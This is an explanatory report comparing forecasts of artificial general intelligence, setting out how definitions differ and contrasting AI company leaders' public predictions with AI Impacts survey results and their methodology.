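# Forecasts of AGI within a few years: what AI company leaders predict, what researchers estimate, and why they differ

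## What is being forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most tasks. Leaders of some of the companies that build the strongest AI systems expect it within one to four years of early 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND. On that view, AI may outperform humans at most tasks by about the end of 2030. Researchers who publish on AI have given later dates. In December 2024, AI Impacts, a Berkeley group that has surveyed these researchers since 2016, asked them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2042, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), a Hungarian press report on the survey.

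Those dates are twelve years apart partly because the forecasters disagree about AI, and partly because the first forecast covers most tasks and the second covers every task.

### Definitions of AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Sarma and colleagues point out that this leaves open which tasks count and how many of them make up "most". The definition also leaves open whether AGI needs robots. If desk work accounts for more than half of economic value, software alone might qualify. The charter dates from 2018. AGI takes up less space in the principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in 2026, as heise online noted in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

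A survey needs a more precise definition, because hundreds of people have to answer the same question. AI Impacts asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), the report by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the 2023 survey, defines HLMI as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts told respondents to ignore tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to think of "feasibility, not adoption". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this a very high bar in *AI Impacts Survey*, and he is right about the wording. A system that outperformed every lawyer and programmer would still fall short of HLMI if it could not wire a house, or if it cost more than an electrician to do so.

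The same survey also asks about the full automation of labour (FAOL), which arrives when unaided machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist of tasks, so FAOL and HLMI ought to be nearly the same event, but in the 2024 round respondents' forecast gave FAOL even odds by 2098, 56 years later than HLMI. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. They told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both questions, so Sarma and colleagues misread the survey when they describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment on top of capability, which would have explained the gap.

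HLMI also has an older and easier meaning. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 whose questionnaire described HLMI as a machine able to do most jobs no worse than an ordinary person does them. Such a machine doesn't have to handle every profession or outperform human workers, and it can cost any amount. Sarma and colleagues use the harder definition in their summary and the easier one in their chapter on definitions, without noting the difference. Comparing HLMI dates from the two surveys means comparing forecasts of different things.

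The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and skilled forecasters the same questions, uses a definition of AGI that covers only non-physical work and so doesn't require robots. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) specifies a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, a person better at the job than nine in ten colleagues, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and running it may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The comparison is with human performance in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise if professionals later improve with AI's help. A footnote on the same page instead describes AGI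 as outperforming "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", which replaces the 90th-percentile professional with the best one and doesn't say that the system must do this in every occupation.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, distinguishes "minimal AGI" from full AGI. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. Legg expects it three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Legg has also used a similar wording, "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks". In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that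 this sets a lower bar than the one he and Legg had publicly discussed a year earlier. A forecast for minimal AGI will be earlier than one for full AGI, and headlines about AGI seldom specify which one the speaker meant.

| Target | What the system must do | Robots? | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI (Legg) | Cognitive tasks most people typically perform | No | None |
| HLMI, older meaning (Müller and Bostrom) | Most professions, as well as a typical human | Probably some | None |
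| AGI in the charter (OpenAI) | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Unclear | None |
| AGI for LEAP (Forecasting Research Institute) | Beat the 90th-percentile professional at 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | No | Five times human cost |
| HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | Every task, better than human workers | Yes | Cheaper than humans |
| FAOL (Grace and colleagues) | Every occupation, better than human workers | Yes | Cheaper than humans |

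The rows run roughly from easier to harder, though the middle ones can't be strictly ordered. Some company leaders' targets would fall between rows. According to NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk's Bold Timeline* (2026), Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. His target sets a high standard of quality but includes no physical work.

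Under a loose enough definition, the date given for AGI can even be in the past. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report on the results, 22.3% of them believe such a system already exists. The percentage deserves little weight because the sample is small, but it is hard to imagine as many researchers saying that HLMI already exists.

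The choice of definition matters most to people with the shortest timelines. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, writes in *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026) that when someone expects powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition "can easily double or triple" the median forecast. Her example is AI research. The first milestone, adequacy, is reached when AI systems could keep research going at any pace above zero after every human at an AI company stopped work. Parity is reached when removing the AI systems would slow research more than removing the people. Supremacy is reached when research would speed up if the people left, as a chess program plays better per dollar without a human partner. A news story could describe either adequacy or parity as "AI that does AI research", but in April 2026 Cotra thought adequacy was very close and parity perhaps another couple of years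 beyond it.

### Capability, deployment and social change

All these definitions concern what AI can do. Other forecasters have in mind what people do with it, or what happens to the economy as a result. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages:

- A capability exists when some AI system first has it, probably inside the company that built the system.
- Deployment comes when companies and other users build the capability into widely used products or ways of working.
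- Society changes when AI has a measurable, large-scale effect on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states.

Computer scientists usually forecast the first stage, and economists usually forecast the third. As Sarma and colleagues observe, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right.

There is also disagreement about how quickly one stage will follow another. When American factories switched to electricity, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. The transition to AI could be faster, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own introduction. But the ChatGPT figure measures how fast people took up a product, while the electricity figure measures how long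 factories needed to get more output from a new technology, so AI could be adopted quickly and still affect the economy slowly.

### Medians and conditions

A careful forecast of AGI is a probability distribution over the years in which it might arrive, usually with some probability on "much later" or "never". The median date is the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived. A forecaster whose median is 2042 can still think 2032 quite possible.

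Grace and colleagues built such curves from three pairs of a year and a probability supplied by each respondent. They fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. In 2023 the average curve for HLMI reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. Someone who warns that AI could do every task by 2027 and someone who reports that researchers expect it around 2047 may thus be describing different points on the same curve.

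Many published dates are also conditional on an assumption. Respondents to the HLMI question had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so their dates would not be wrong if a war or a depression halted research. The FAOL question did not include this assumption.

In LEAP's case the condition changes the date itself. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert answered 80%. They then gave a year on the assumption that this happens, and the median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. To drop the assumption, multiply:

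P(AGI by 2050) = 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

On this reading, the chance by 2050 is 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.50 ÷ 0.80), which is halfway between its values for 2050 and 2065. Linear interpolation therefore puts the unconditional median at about 2057. The conversion is rough because it combines two panel medians as if one person had given both, but it moves the median about seven years later without any change in the panel's opinions.

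Wording alone can change a forecast considerably. For example, a hypothetical forecaster, Ana, has one settled view of how AI will develop, and three people ask her for her median date, each wording the question differently.

The first question is when an AI system will exist that can handle the cognitive tasks of a typical person. Ana answers 2030, because she thinks the software is close and a single working system in one company's data centre would count. The second is when unaided machines will be able to do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. She answers 2042, allowing twelve more years for robots to become able to plumb a bathroom for less than a plumber charges. The third is when machines will actually have taken over all that work. She answers 2060, because factories must build the robots, regulators must approve them, and firms will be slow to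 replace equipment that still runs.

Ana has not contradicted herself. For any given year, her answers only need to make each event no more likely than the one before it, because machines cannot take over work they are unable to do. For 2042, she might give the three events probabilities of 80%, 50% and 15%. She would contradict herself if she answered 2042 to the first question and 2030 to the second.

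Wording cannot explain every gap between groups of forecasters. LEAP's target leaves out physical work and permits five times the human cost, so on most readings it is easier than HLMI, and a single forecaster should date it earlier. Yet LEAP's experts gave 2050, even assuming that AGI arrives this century, while the AI Impacts respondents gave 2042 for HLMI.

### Leaders, staff and academics

Who makes a forecast matters, so this report distinguishes three groups. Company leaders are the founders, chief executives and chief scientists who speak for the companies that build the strongest AI systems. Industry staff work at AI companies and answer surveys as individuals. Academic researchers work at universities or are included in surveys because they have published at research conferences.

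AI Impacts, which runs the best-known survey, draws its sample from people who publish at leading AI venues (six of them in the 2023 and 2024 rounds, including the NeurIPS and ICML conferences). Anyone with a paper there is eligible, regardless of employer. The respondents in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* are therefore not a university sample, although commentators often contrast them with "the industry". They also don't represent the industry well. Portfolio adds that the survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies, who are closest to the newest systems, are probably under-represented because those companies publish less and less at these venues.

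"Industry" can likewise mean a chief executive on a stage or an engineer answering a questionnaire, at a company that trains the largest models or one that only uses them. Interviews with named groups get closer to a clean comparison. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers at companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and at universities such as Berkeley and Stanford. The academics were more sceptical that using AI to improve AI would lead to explosive growth. This split is worth following up, but a sample of 25 people, chosen for their prominence, can't show how the two professions differ overall. The split also concerns what happens once AI can do AI research, not when AGI will arrive. On the arrival date, Sarma and colleagues report that even people with similar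 training, at the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

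## What company leaders have said

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has given one of the earliest forecasts of any company leader. In January 2025 he wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" was most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027.

His reasoning starts from the observation that models improve at a fairly steady rate as companies spend more on training them. In his illustration, a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Better methods also keep cutting the cost of any given level of performance, which he guessed falls about fourfold a year. Companies had also just begun to scale up reinforcement learning, a second stage of training that teaches models to reason in steps. They had spent little on it so far, so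 he expected large gains from spending more. AI smarter than almost everyone would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and he was sure that several American companies would have the chips by 2026 or 2027.

In this argument about money and hardware, Amodei doesn't say where on the curve human-level performance lies, so a reader can't check how the spending leads to the date. "Most likely" is also compatible with a later median date. Someone who gave 2026 and 2027 together a 30% chance, and spread the other 70% evenly over the following 25 years, could call those two years the most likely and still have a median date of about 2035.

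In March 2025, Anthropic (2025) told the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had asked for advice on an AI action plan, that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". On the first page of the same document, the company wrote without hedging that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. On its website, Anthropic said it expected powerful AI to emerge "in late 2026 or early 2027".

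The forecast on Anthropic's website is stronger than the one the company gave the government. "As soon as" introduces the earliest plausible date, but the website version presented it as the expected date and left out most of 2027. On the website, Anthropic credited the forecast to Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, but Amodei has summarised that essay more cautiously. In *The adolescence of technology*, Amodei (2026) recalled having written that powerful AI could be one to two years away but "could also be considerably further out".

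Anthropic defines "powerful AI" as a system that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The system can use any interface available to a person doing digital work, work on its own for hours, days or weeks, and operate laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections, though it needs no body of its own. This definition requires better work than LEAP's 90th-percentile professional, but it covers most disciplines rather than every occupation and sets no limit on cost.

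Amodei made a more forceful claim elsewhere in the January 2026 essay, in a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He wrote that if exponential progress continues, AI that surpasses people at essentially everything "cannot possibly be more than a few years" away, but added that the continuation "is not certain". Most of the uncertainty is about whether exponential progress will continue. A sceptic can doubt that it will and still accept Amodei's conditional claim, because AI that keeps improving exponentially until it surpasses people will do so fairly soon.

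The following month, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026), a written commentary on the interview, he gave a 90% chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for powerful AI, within ten years (by early 2036).

Even this more cautious forecast is far above the expert panel's. Converted to an unconditional probability, LEAP's median forecast is about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (0.80 × 0.25), compared with Amodei's 90% by 2036. The targets differ, but both consist mainly of desk work done to a very high standard, so the difference in wording probably explains little of the gap.

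Amodei also has to base spending on his forecasts, and there he allows for error. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, reported his warning that if forecasts of AI growth are off by just a year, "then you go bankrupt". His caution shows that he thinks an error of a year is likely enough to plan around, but not that he privately expects AGI later, since growth in sales could lag well behind growth in capability.

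By September 2026, Amodei had a new reason to expect early dates. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. He concluded that companies should slow down, which would make the dates later but give researchers an "extra year or two" to make models safer before they reach critical levels of capability. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws that would include speed limits on AI's improvement of itself.

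The proposals make his forecast harder to judge. If companies slow down and powerful AI has not appeared by the end of 2027, he could fairly reply that his date assumed they would continue at full speed, but he didn't state that assumption in January 2025. Few forecasters state such assumptions, although the arrival date depends partly on what governments and companies decide. Company leaders have more influence over those decisions than most survey respondents do.

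### The open forecasts compared

Sam Altman said in January 2025 that AGI would arrive within the presidential term that ends in January 2029, and Anthropic later gave the White House a forecast with the same end date. Elon Musk has forecast AI that can do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, made a narrower forecast in May 2026. He put the chance of an AI system building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028.

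The table lists these alongside the latest forecasts from Google DeepMind founders Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis. None of the deadlines had passed by November 2026.

| Speaker | Date of statement | What will arrive | When | Stated likelihood | Stated condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | January 2025 | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026–2027 | "Most likely" | Millions of chips, at least tens of billions of dollars |
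| Altman | January 2025 | AGI | By January 2029 | No figure | None |
| Anthropic, to the White House | March 2025 | Powerful AI | As soon as late 2026 or 2027 | "Could" | Current research trajectories |
| Anthropic, on its website | March 2025 | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | "Will" | None |
| Amodei | January 2026 | AI better than humans at essentially everything | Within a few years | No figure | Exponential progress continues |
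| Amodei | February 2026 | "Country of geniuses" | By early 2036 | 90% | None |
| Musk | 2026 | AI that does anything digital at a superhuman level | End of 2027 | No figure | None |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI that builds its successor without humans | By 2027; by end of 2028 | About 30%; about 60% | None |
| Legg | September 2026 | Minimal AGI | By 2028 | 50% | None |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI with the full cognitive range of the human brain | 2028–2029 | No figure | None |

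Only three of the ten rows contain a probability. Without one, it is hard to judge afterwards how good a forecast was. If there is no AGI by January 2029, Altman will have been wrong. That would be a serious mistake if he was 95% sure, but only slight bad luck if he was 55% sure. His statement doesn't show how sure he was.

Clark's forecast is easier to judge. A common method is to square the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. His 60% will score 0.16 if AI builds its own successor by the end of 2028 and 0.36 if it doesn't. A sceptic who said 20% would score 0.64 if it happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. One event can't settle who is the better forecaster.

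Legg and Hassabis have each proposed a test for whether AGI has been achieved. According to The Decoder, Legg's test first requires an AI system to pass every typical human cognitive task. Teams of people then search for weak points, with full access to the system's details, and the system qualifies if they have found none after several months. Hassabis suggests training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) calls this the Einstein Test. Very few people could pass it, so a system might pass Legg's test years before it could pass this one.

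These public statements are good evidence of what well-placed people are willing to assert, but weaker evidence of what they believe, because a founder who is raising money has reasons to sound confident. Their value as evidence of when AGI will arrive depends entirely on the reasons given for them, and most statements include few.

Company leaders know things outsiders don't because they see new models before release. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis said that everyone can use pretty much what the leading companies have, with a delay of "just a few months". Seeing models a few months early helps in forecasting the next one, but it should matter much less in judging whether AGI will arrive in 2028 or 2050.

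### Hassabis's changing date

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and led it for about sixteen years. He recently became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Interviewers often ask him when he expects AGI, so it is easy to track how his forecast has changed.

In January 2025, Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis thought AGI was "probably three to five years away", or 2028 to 2030, as Kantrowitz (2025) reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*. By June he had moved his forecast later, giving perhaps a 50% chance of AGI within five to ten years, according to an account of an interview in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, *Nobel ödüllü Google Deepmind CEO'su Demis Hassabis'ten kritik yapay genel zeka öngörüsü*. He was still saying five to ten years in December, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).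 He repeated that range, which by then meant 2031 to 2036, at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, in an answer that *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) quotes at length.

Hassabis's forecasts moved earlier over the rest of 2026. In the spring he saw a "very good chance" of AGI within five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. At Stanford, soon after Google's developer conference in May, he named 2030, plus or minus a year. (The automated transcript has "20, 30", but Marcus, working from the recording, gives 2030.) In October he told a profile writer for *WSJ Magazine* that he expected AGI within two to three years, in 2028 or 2029. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said in the profile, which Mint also published as *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*.

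The middle of his range moved from mid-2033 in January 2026 to spring 2029 in October, a shift of more than four years. But in January 2025 he had predicted three to five years, a range also centred on early 2029. His latest forecast is therefore almost exactly where it was 21 months before, so "nearer and nearer" describes his forecasts during 2026 but not the longer record. The profile understates the latest change because it gives his estimate from earlier in 2026 as three to five years and omits the five to ten years he gave at Davos. The Free Press Journal noted that news outlets disagree about his earlier figures and called the trajectory disputed.

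Hassabis's date may have moved partly because his definition of AGI changed. At Davos, he said AGI must have all human cognitive abilities, including the ability to invent a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art. He also required physical intelligence, with elite athletes as his example, and said robotics was still "way off". The October profile describes AGI as the full cognitive range of the human brain and doesn't mention bodies. If he no longer requires physical intelligence, his date would be earlier even if his view of the software hadn't changed. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in June 2025 he was already predicting five to ten years with a definition that was cognitive only.

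Marcus agrees with the position Hassabis took in January and shares his definition of AGI. He argues that AGI will not arrive this decade, for the reasons Hassabis gave at Davos. The Davos and Stanford forecasts are closer than Marcus suggests when he presents them as if they came from two different men, since one range ends in 2031 and the other starts that year. The October forecast, however, no longer overlaps with the Davos one.

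At Stanford, Hassabis gave some reasons for changing his forecast. He said that AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps, had become useful in people's work that year, and that some developments had arrived earlier than he expected. He also said that society needs to hear that AGI is close because there isn't long to prepare. Tom's Guide reports that he has acknowledged using urgent language partly to make governments and economists take AI more seriously. Someone who wants to prompt action will naturally stress the early end of a range, even if the warning is sincere and accurate.

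In January, Hassabis thought AGI would probably need "one or two more big breakthroughs", for example in continual learning, which would let a model keep learning after its training ends (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*). He did not attach this condition to the October date. If he still believes this, his two to three years must include the time needed to make those breakthroughs, and nobody can reliably predict how long that will take.

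### Legg's fixed date

In a 2011 blog post, Legg gave even odds of AGI by 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* (2023). Ten years earlier, he had read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which persuaded him that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. His one condition was that nothing "crazy" happened in the meantime, such as a nuclear war. He repeated the forecast in 2023, 2024 and 2025. In September 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that he was still "comfortable" with it, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

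Keeping the same date for so long is different from keeping the same view. Suppose that in 2011 a forecaster gave AGI a 30% chance of arriving by autumn 2026, a 20% chance of arriving between then and the end of 2028, and a 50% chance of arriving later or never. Autumn 2026 comes and AGI has not arrived. The 30% is gone, and 20 of the remaining 70 points fall before the end of 2028:

20 ÷ 70 ≈ 29%

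Without new evidence, the forecast should therefore have dropped from 50% to 29%. A forecaster who still says 50% must either think recent progress is strong evidence for an early date or have made the target easier.

Legg may have done both. He finds recent progress impressive. In March 2024 he said that AGI no longer looked far away, because large models could do more and more. ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024) records him defining AGI then as a system that can do the cognitive things people do "and possibly more". His 50% now applies to minimal AGI, the bar that Marcus considers too low. "By 2028" is also vague. From September 2026, the start of 2028 is about 15 months away and the end is about 27.

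Legg gives an early date for AGI, but people seldom quote his forecast for its deployment. At the same event in 2024, he said practical deployment was "decades away" because the cost of AI has to fall and robotics has to mature before companies adopt it widely.

### OpenAI's target for March 2028

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This date is a target, though news reports often list it alongside forecasts. A manager can sensibly set a target that has only a one-in-three chance of being met, because an ambitious date concentrates effort. Missing the date therefore wouldn't show that anyone at OpenAI had held a false belief.

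OpenAI repeated the target in a September 2026 post, *Research acceleration*, and announced that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines the intern as a system that handles well-defined research tasks that take a few days, while people direct the work. That is some evidence that the company can reach its milestones, though OpenAI made the measurements itself and the step from intern to researcher is much larger.

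Clark's odds can be roughly compared with OpenAI's March 2028 date for an automated researcher. If his 30% is for the end of 2027, a straight line to his 60% for the end of 2028 gives about 38% in March 2028. His milestone is probably harder than OpenAI's because it requires an AI system that needs no human involvement, so 38% may be too low for OpenAI's. Even so, someone who expects very fast progress can think a milestone of this kind will probably not be reached by March 2028.

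Targets and forecasts can also be hard to tell apart. DeepMind's founders expected the project they began in 2010 to take twenty years, and in spring 2026 Hassabis described it as "pretty much on track". His estimate at Stanford, 2030, is therefore also the company's original target date. A founder is naturally attached to his original schedule, but during the second half of 2025 Hassabis gave ranges that ran to 2035, so he was willing to say publicly that the project might finish late.

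### Disagreement among leaders

Leaders of rival AI companies disagree about AGI, including whether it has already been achieved. At Davos, Kantrowitz told Hassabis that Altman wished people would agree that AI had already "whooshed by" AGI. "No, absolutely not," Hassabis replied, adding that nobody should turn AGI into a marketing term. Legg likewise told the *Financial Times* that it was premature to declare AGI achieved, although executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had recently done so. At Stanford, Hassabis called some of his peers "way too certain" and suggested that the public may be sensing ulterior motives, such as raising money.

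Hassabis and Legg still expect AGI soon, so they disagree with other leaders mostly about how confident to be and whether current systems count as AGI. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in July 2026 that AI agents had advanced more slowly than he had expected. He was not forecasting a date for AGI, and his remark may partly reflect the agents he sees at Meta. But Hassabis cited agents' progress that same year as a reason to expect AGI sooner.

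## Surveys of AI researchers

Company leaders choose when to talk about AGI and what to predict, while researchers in a survey answer someone else's questions anonymously and so have less reason to worry about how a date will sound. AI Impacts asked AI researchers almost the same questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, so its results also show how opinion has changed.

### From answers to a date

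For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from papers published the year before at six leading AI venues. They found email addresses for 20,066 of these people and wrote to them all. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", because mentioning AI's dangers might have attracted people who worry about them. The team tested a $50 reward on a small group, found that it raised the response rate substantially, and offered it to everyone. After at least four reminders, 2,778 people took part, 15% of those whose addresses worked.

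The survey software randomly assigned each respondent to estimate the date of either HLMI, when machines can do every task, or FAOL, when they can do every occupation. In 2023 this produced 1,714 usable answers for HLMI and 774 for FAOL. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have had similar opinions about AI, so any large difference between their dates has to come from the questions.

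The software also chose between two ways of asking about time, and each respondent kept the same one throughout:

- With fixed probabilities, respondents said how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible.
- With fixed years, they said how likely HLMI was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. (Most other questions used 50 years instead of 40. The 40 was a slip in an earlier round, and the team kept it so that the rounds would stay comparable.)

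Either way, a respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to these pairs, which gives a curve whose shape depends on two adjustable numbers. They can then read a probability from the curve for any year. If someone gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60, the fitted curve rises quickly over the first two decades and then flattens out. Two numbers usually can't match three points exactly, so the curve will miss some of the respondent's answers slightly. The curve also has to reach 100% eventually, which conflicts with the view that HLMI may never come. When a respondent wrote "never" in 2023, the team entered 100 million years.

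The team then averages the curves. If F₁(t) is the first respondent's probability of HLMI within t years, F₂(t) the second's, and so on for n respondents, the combined forecast is:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] ÷ n

The published date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. Three invented respondents are enough to reproduce the 2023 result for HLMI:

| Respondent | Chance of HLMI by 2027 | Chance of HLMI by 2047 |
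|---|---|---|
| Expects it soon | 28% | 95% |
| In the middle | 2% | 50% |
| Doubts it | 0% | 5% |
| Average | 10% | 50% |

These three people's average chance for HLMI by 2027 is 10%, the same as in the real survey, although two of them thought it next to impossible. The real 10% shows that some researchers in 2023 took very short timelines seriously, but not that a typical researcher gave HLMI a one-in-ten chance of arriving within four years.

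Tom Adamczewski tested how much these choices matter in a reanalysis of the 2023 data, which AI Impacts introduced in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. According to AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, replacing the gamma distribution with a more flexible curve made hardly any difference, while taking the median across respondents instead of the mean changed the combined curve a lot. Adamczewski had very low confidence, however, that using the median was an improvement. The mean is the right probability for someone who decides to pick one respondent at random and believe whatever that person says. AI Impacts bases its headline dates on the mean, but anyone who wants to know what a typical researcher thinks needs the median.

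### Dates from four rounds

| Round | Even odds of HLMI | Years away | Even odds of FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 or 2138 | 75 or 77 |
| June–August 2022 | 2059 or 2060 | 37 or 38 | 2164 | 104 or 105 |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 56 |

Portfolio gives 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 round, while Grace and colleagues give 2060. The difference is probably due to rounding, because Grace and colleagues also describe that forecast as 37 years away, which would be 2059. Both FAOL figures for the 2016 round come from their paper.

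The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The two are comparable because AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes a rerun of the 2016 survey, with almost all the same questions and authors from the same two conferences. In the 2023 survey, about fourteen months later, the date was thirteen years earlier. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few months after the 2022 respondents answered and almost a year before the 2023 respondents did.

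AI Impacts added four venues in 2023, but this doesn't explain the change, because researchers from the new venues gave dates for HLMI within about three months of those from the other venues. Chance is also unlikely to explain it. Grace and colleagues compared the fixed-probabilities answers from the two rounds, leaving out the most extreme ones, and found that the forecast for HLMI had moved about 12.5 years closer, with a confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4 years.

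It is less clear what the researchers had changed their minds about. Both rounds covered 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a hit song, and the even-odds dates for these moved only one year earlier on average. In the fixed-probabilities comparison, the forecast for proving theorems good enough for top mathematics journals didn't move, although that estimate could be off by about seven years either way. HLMI has to include theorem-proving. Perhaps researchers had revised their view of some harder task that wasn't on the list. A simpler explanation is that their overall impression of AI had changed and they hadn't worked out what this meant for each task. The new impression may still have been more accurate.

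The forecasts differed more between the two ways of asking about time than between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. In 2023, respondents given fixed probabilities put even odds on HLMI by 2040, 17 years away, while those given fixed years put even odds on it by 2057, 34 years away. Fixed years had also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. One possible reason is that a question about the next 40 years makes a wait of that length seem normal, but nobody has shown that this is the cause.

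The difference of 17 years between the two versions suggests that many respondents don't have a settled view, since a researcher who did would give about the same answer to both. The trend is more reliable than any single date. AI Impacts gives each version to about half the respondents in every round, so the wording should shift the date in the same direction each time, and its effect should largely cancel out in comparisons between rounds. The expected date of HLMI could be 2040, 2047 or 2057 depending on how the question is asked, but researchers clearly expected it much sooner in late 2023 than they had in mid-2022.

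### The 2024 round

AI Impacts gathered the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to researchers who had published at the six venues in 2023, and that 2,052 people answered. The response rate was about 10%, down from 15% the year before. The team had invited almost a quarter of those who answered by mistake, so it removed them and analysed the remaining 1,580.

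Since 2016, the forecast date for HLMI has moved 19 years earlier. Because 8 years have also passed, the expected wait has fallen by 27 years, from 45 to 18.

These respondents answered about a month before Amodei, Altman and Hassabis made their January 2025 forecasts, which ranged from 2026 to 2030. Researchers and leaders had seen the same public models, so the timing of the survey doesn't explain the gap between the researchers' 2042 and the leaders' late 2020s. The leaders had also seen unreleased models, but Hassabis estimates that advantage at a few months.

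The 2024 answers are now almost two years old. Between the last two rounds, the HLMI date moved five years earlier in about fourteen months, and at that rate it would now be near 2034. But extending a trend from two points is risky, especially when the date did not change from 2016 to 2022. In 2026, LEAP's experts also gave a median of 2050 for what looks like an easier target, so expert opinion may not have moved that far.

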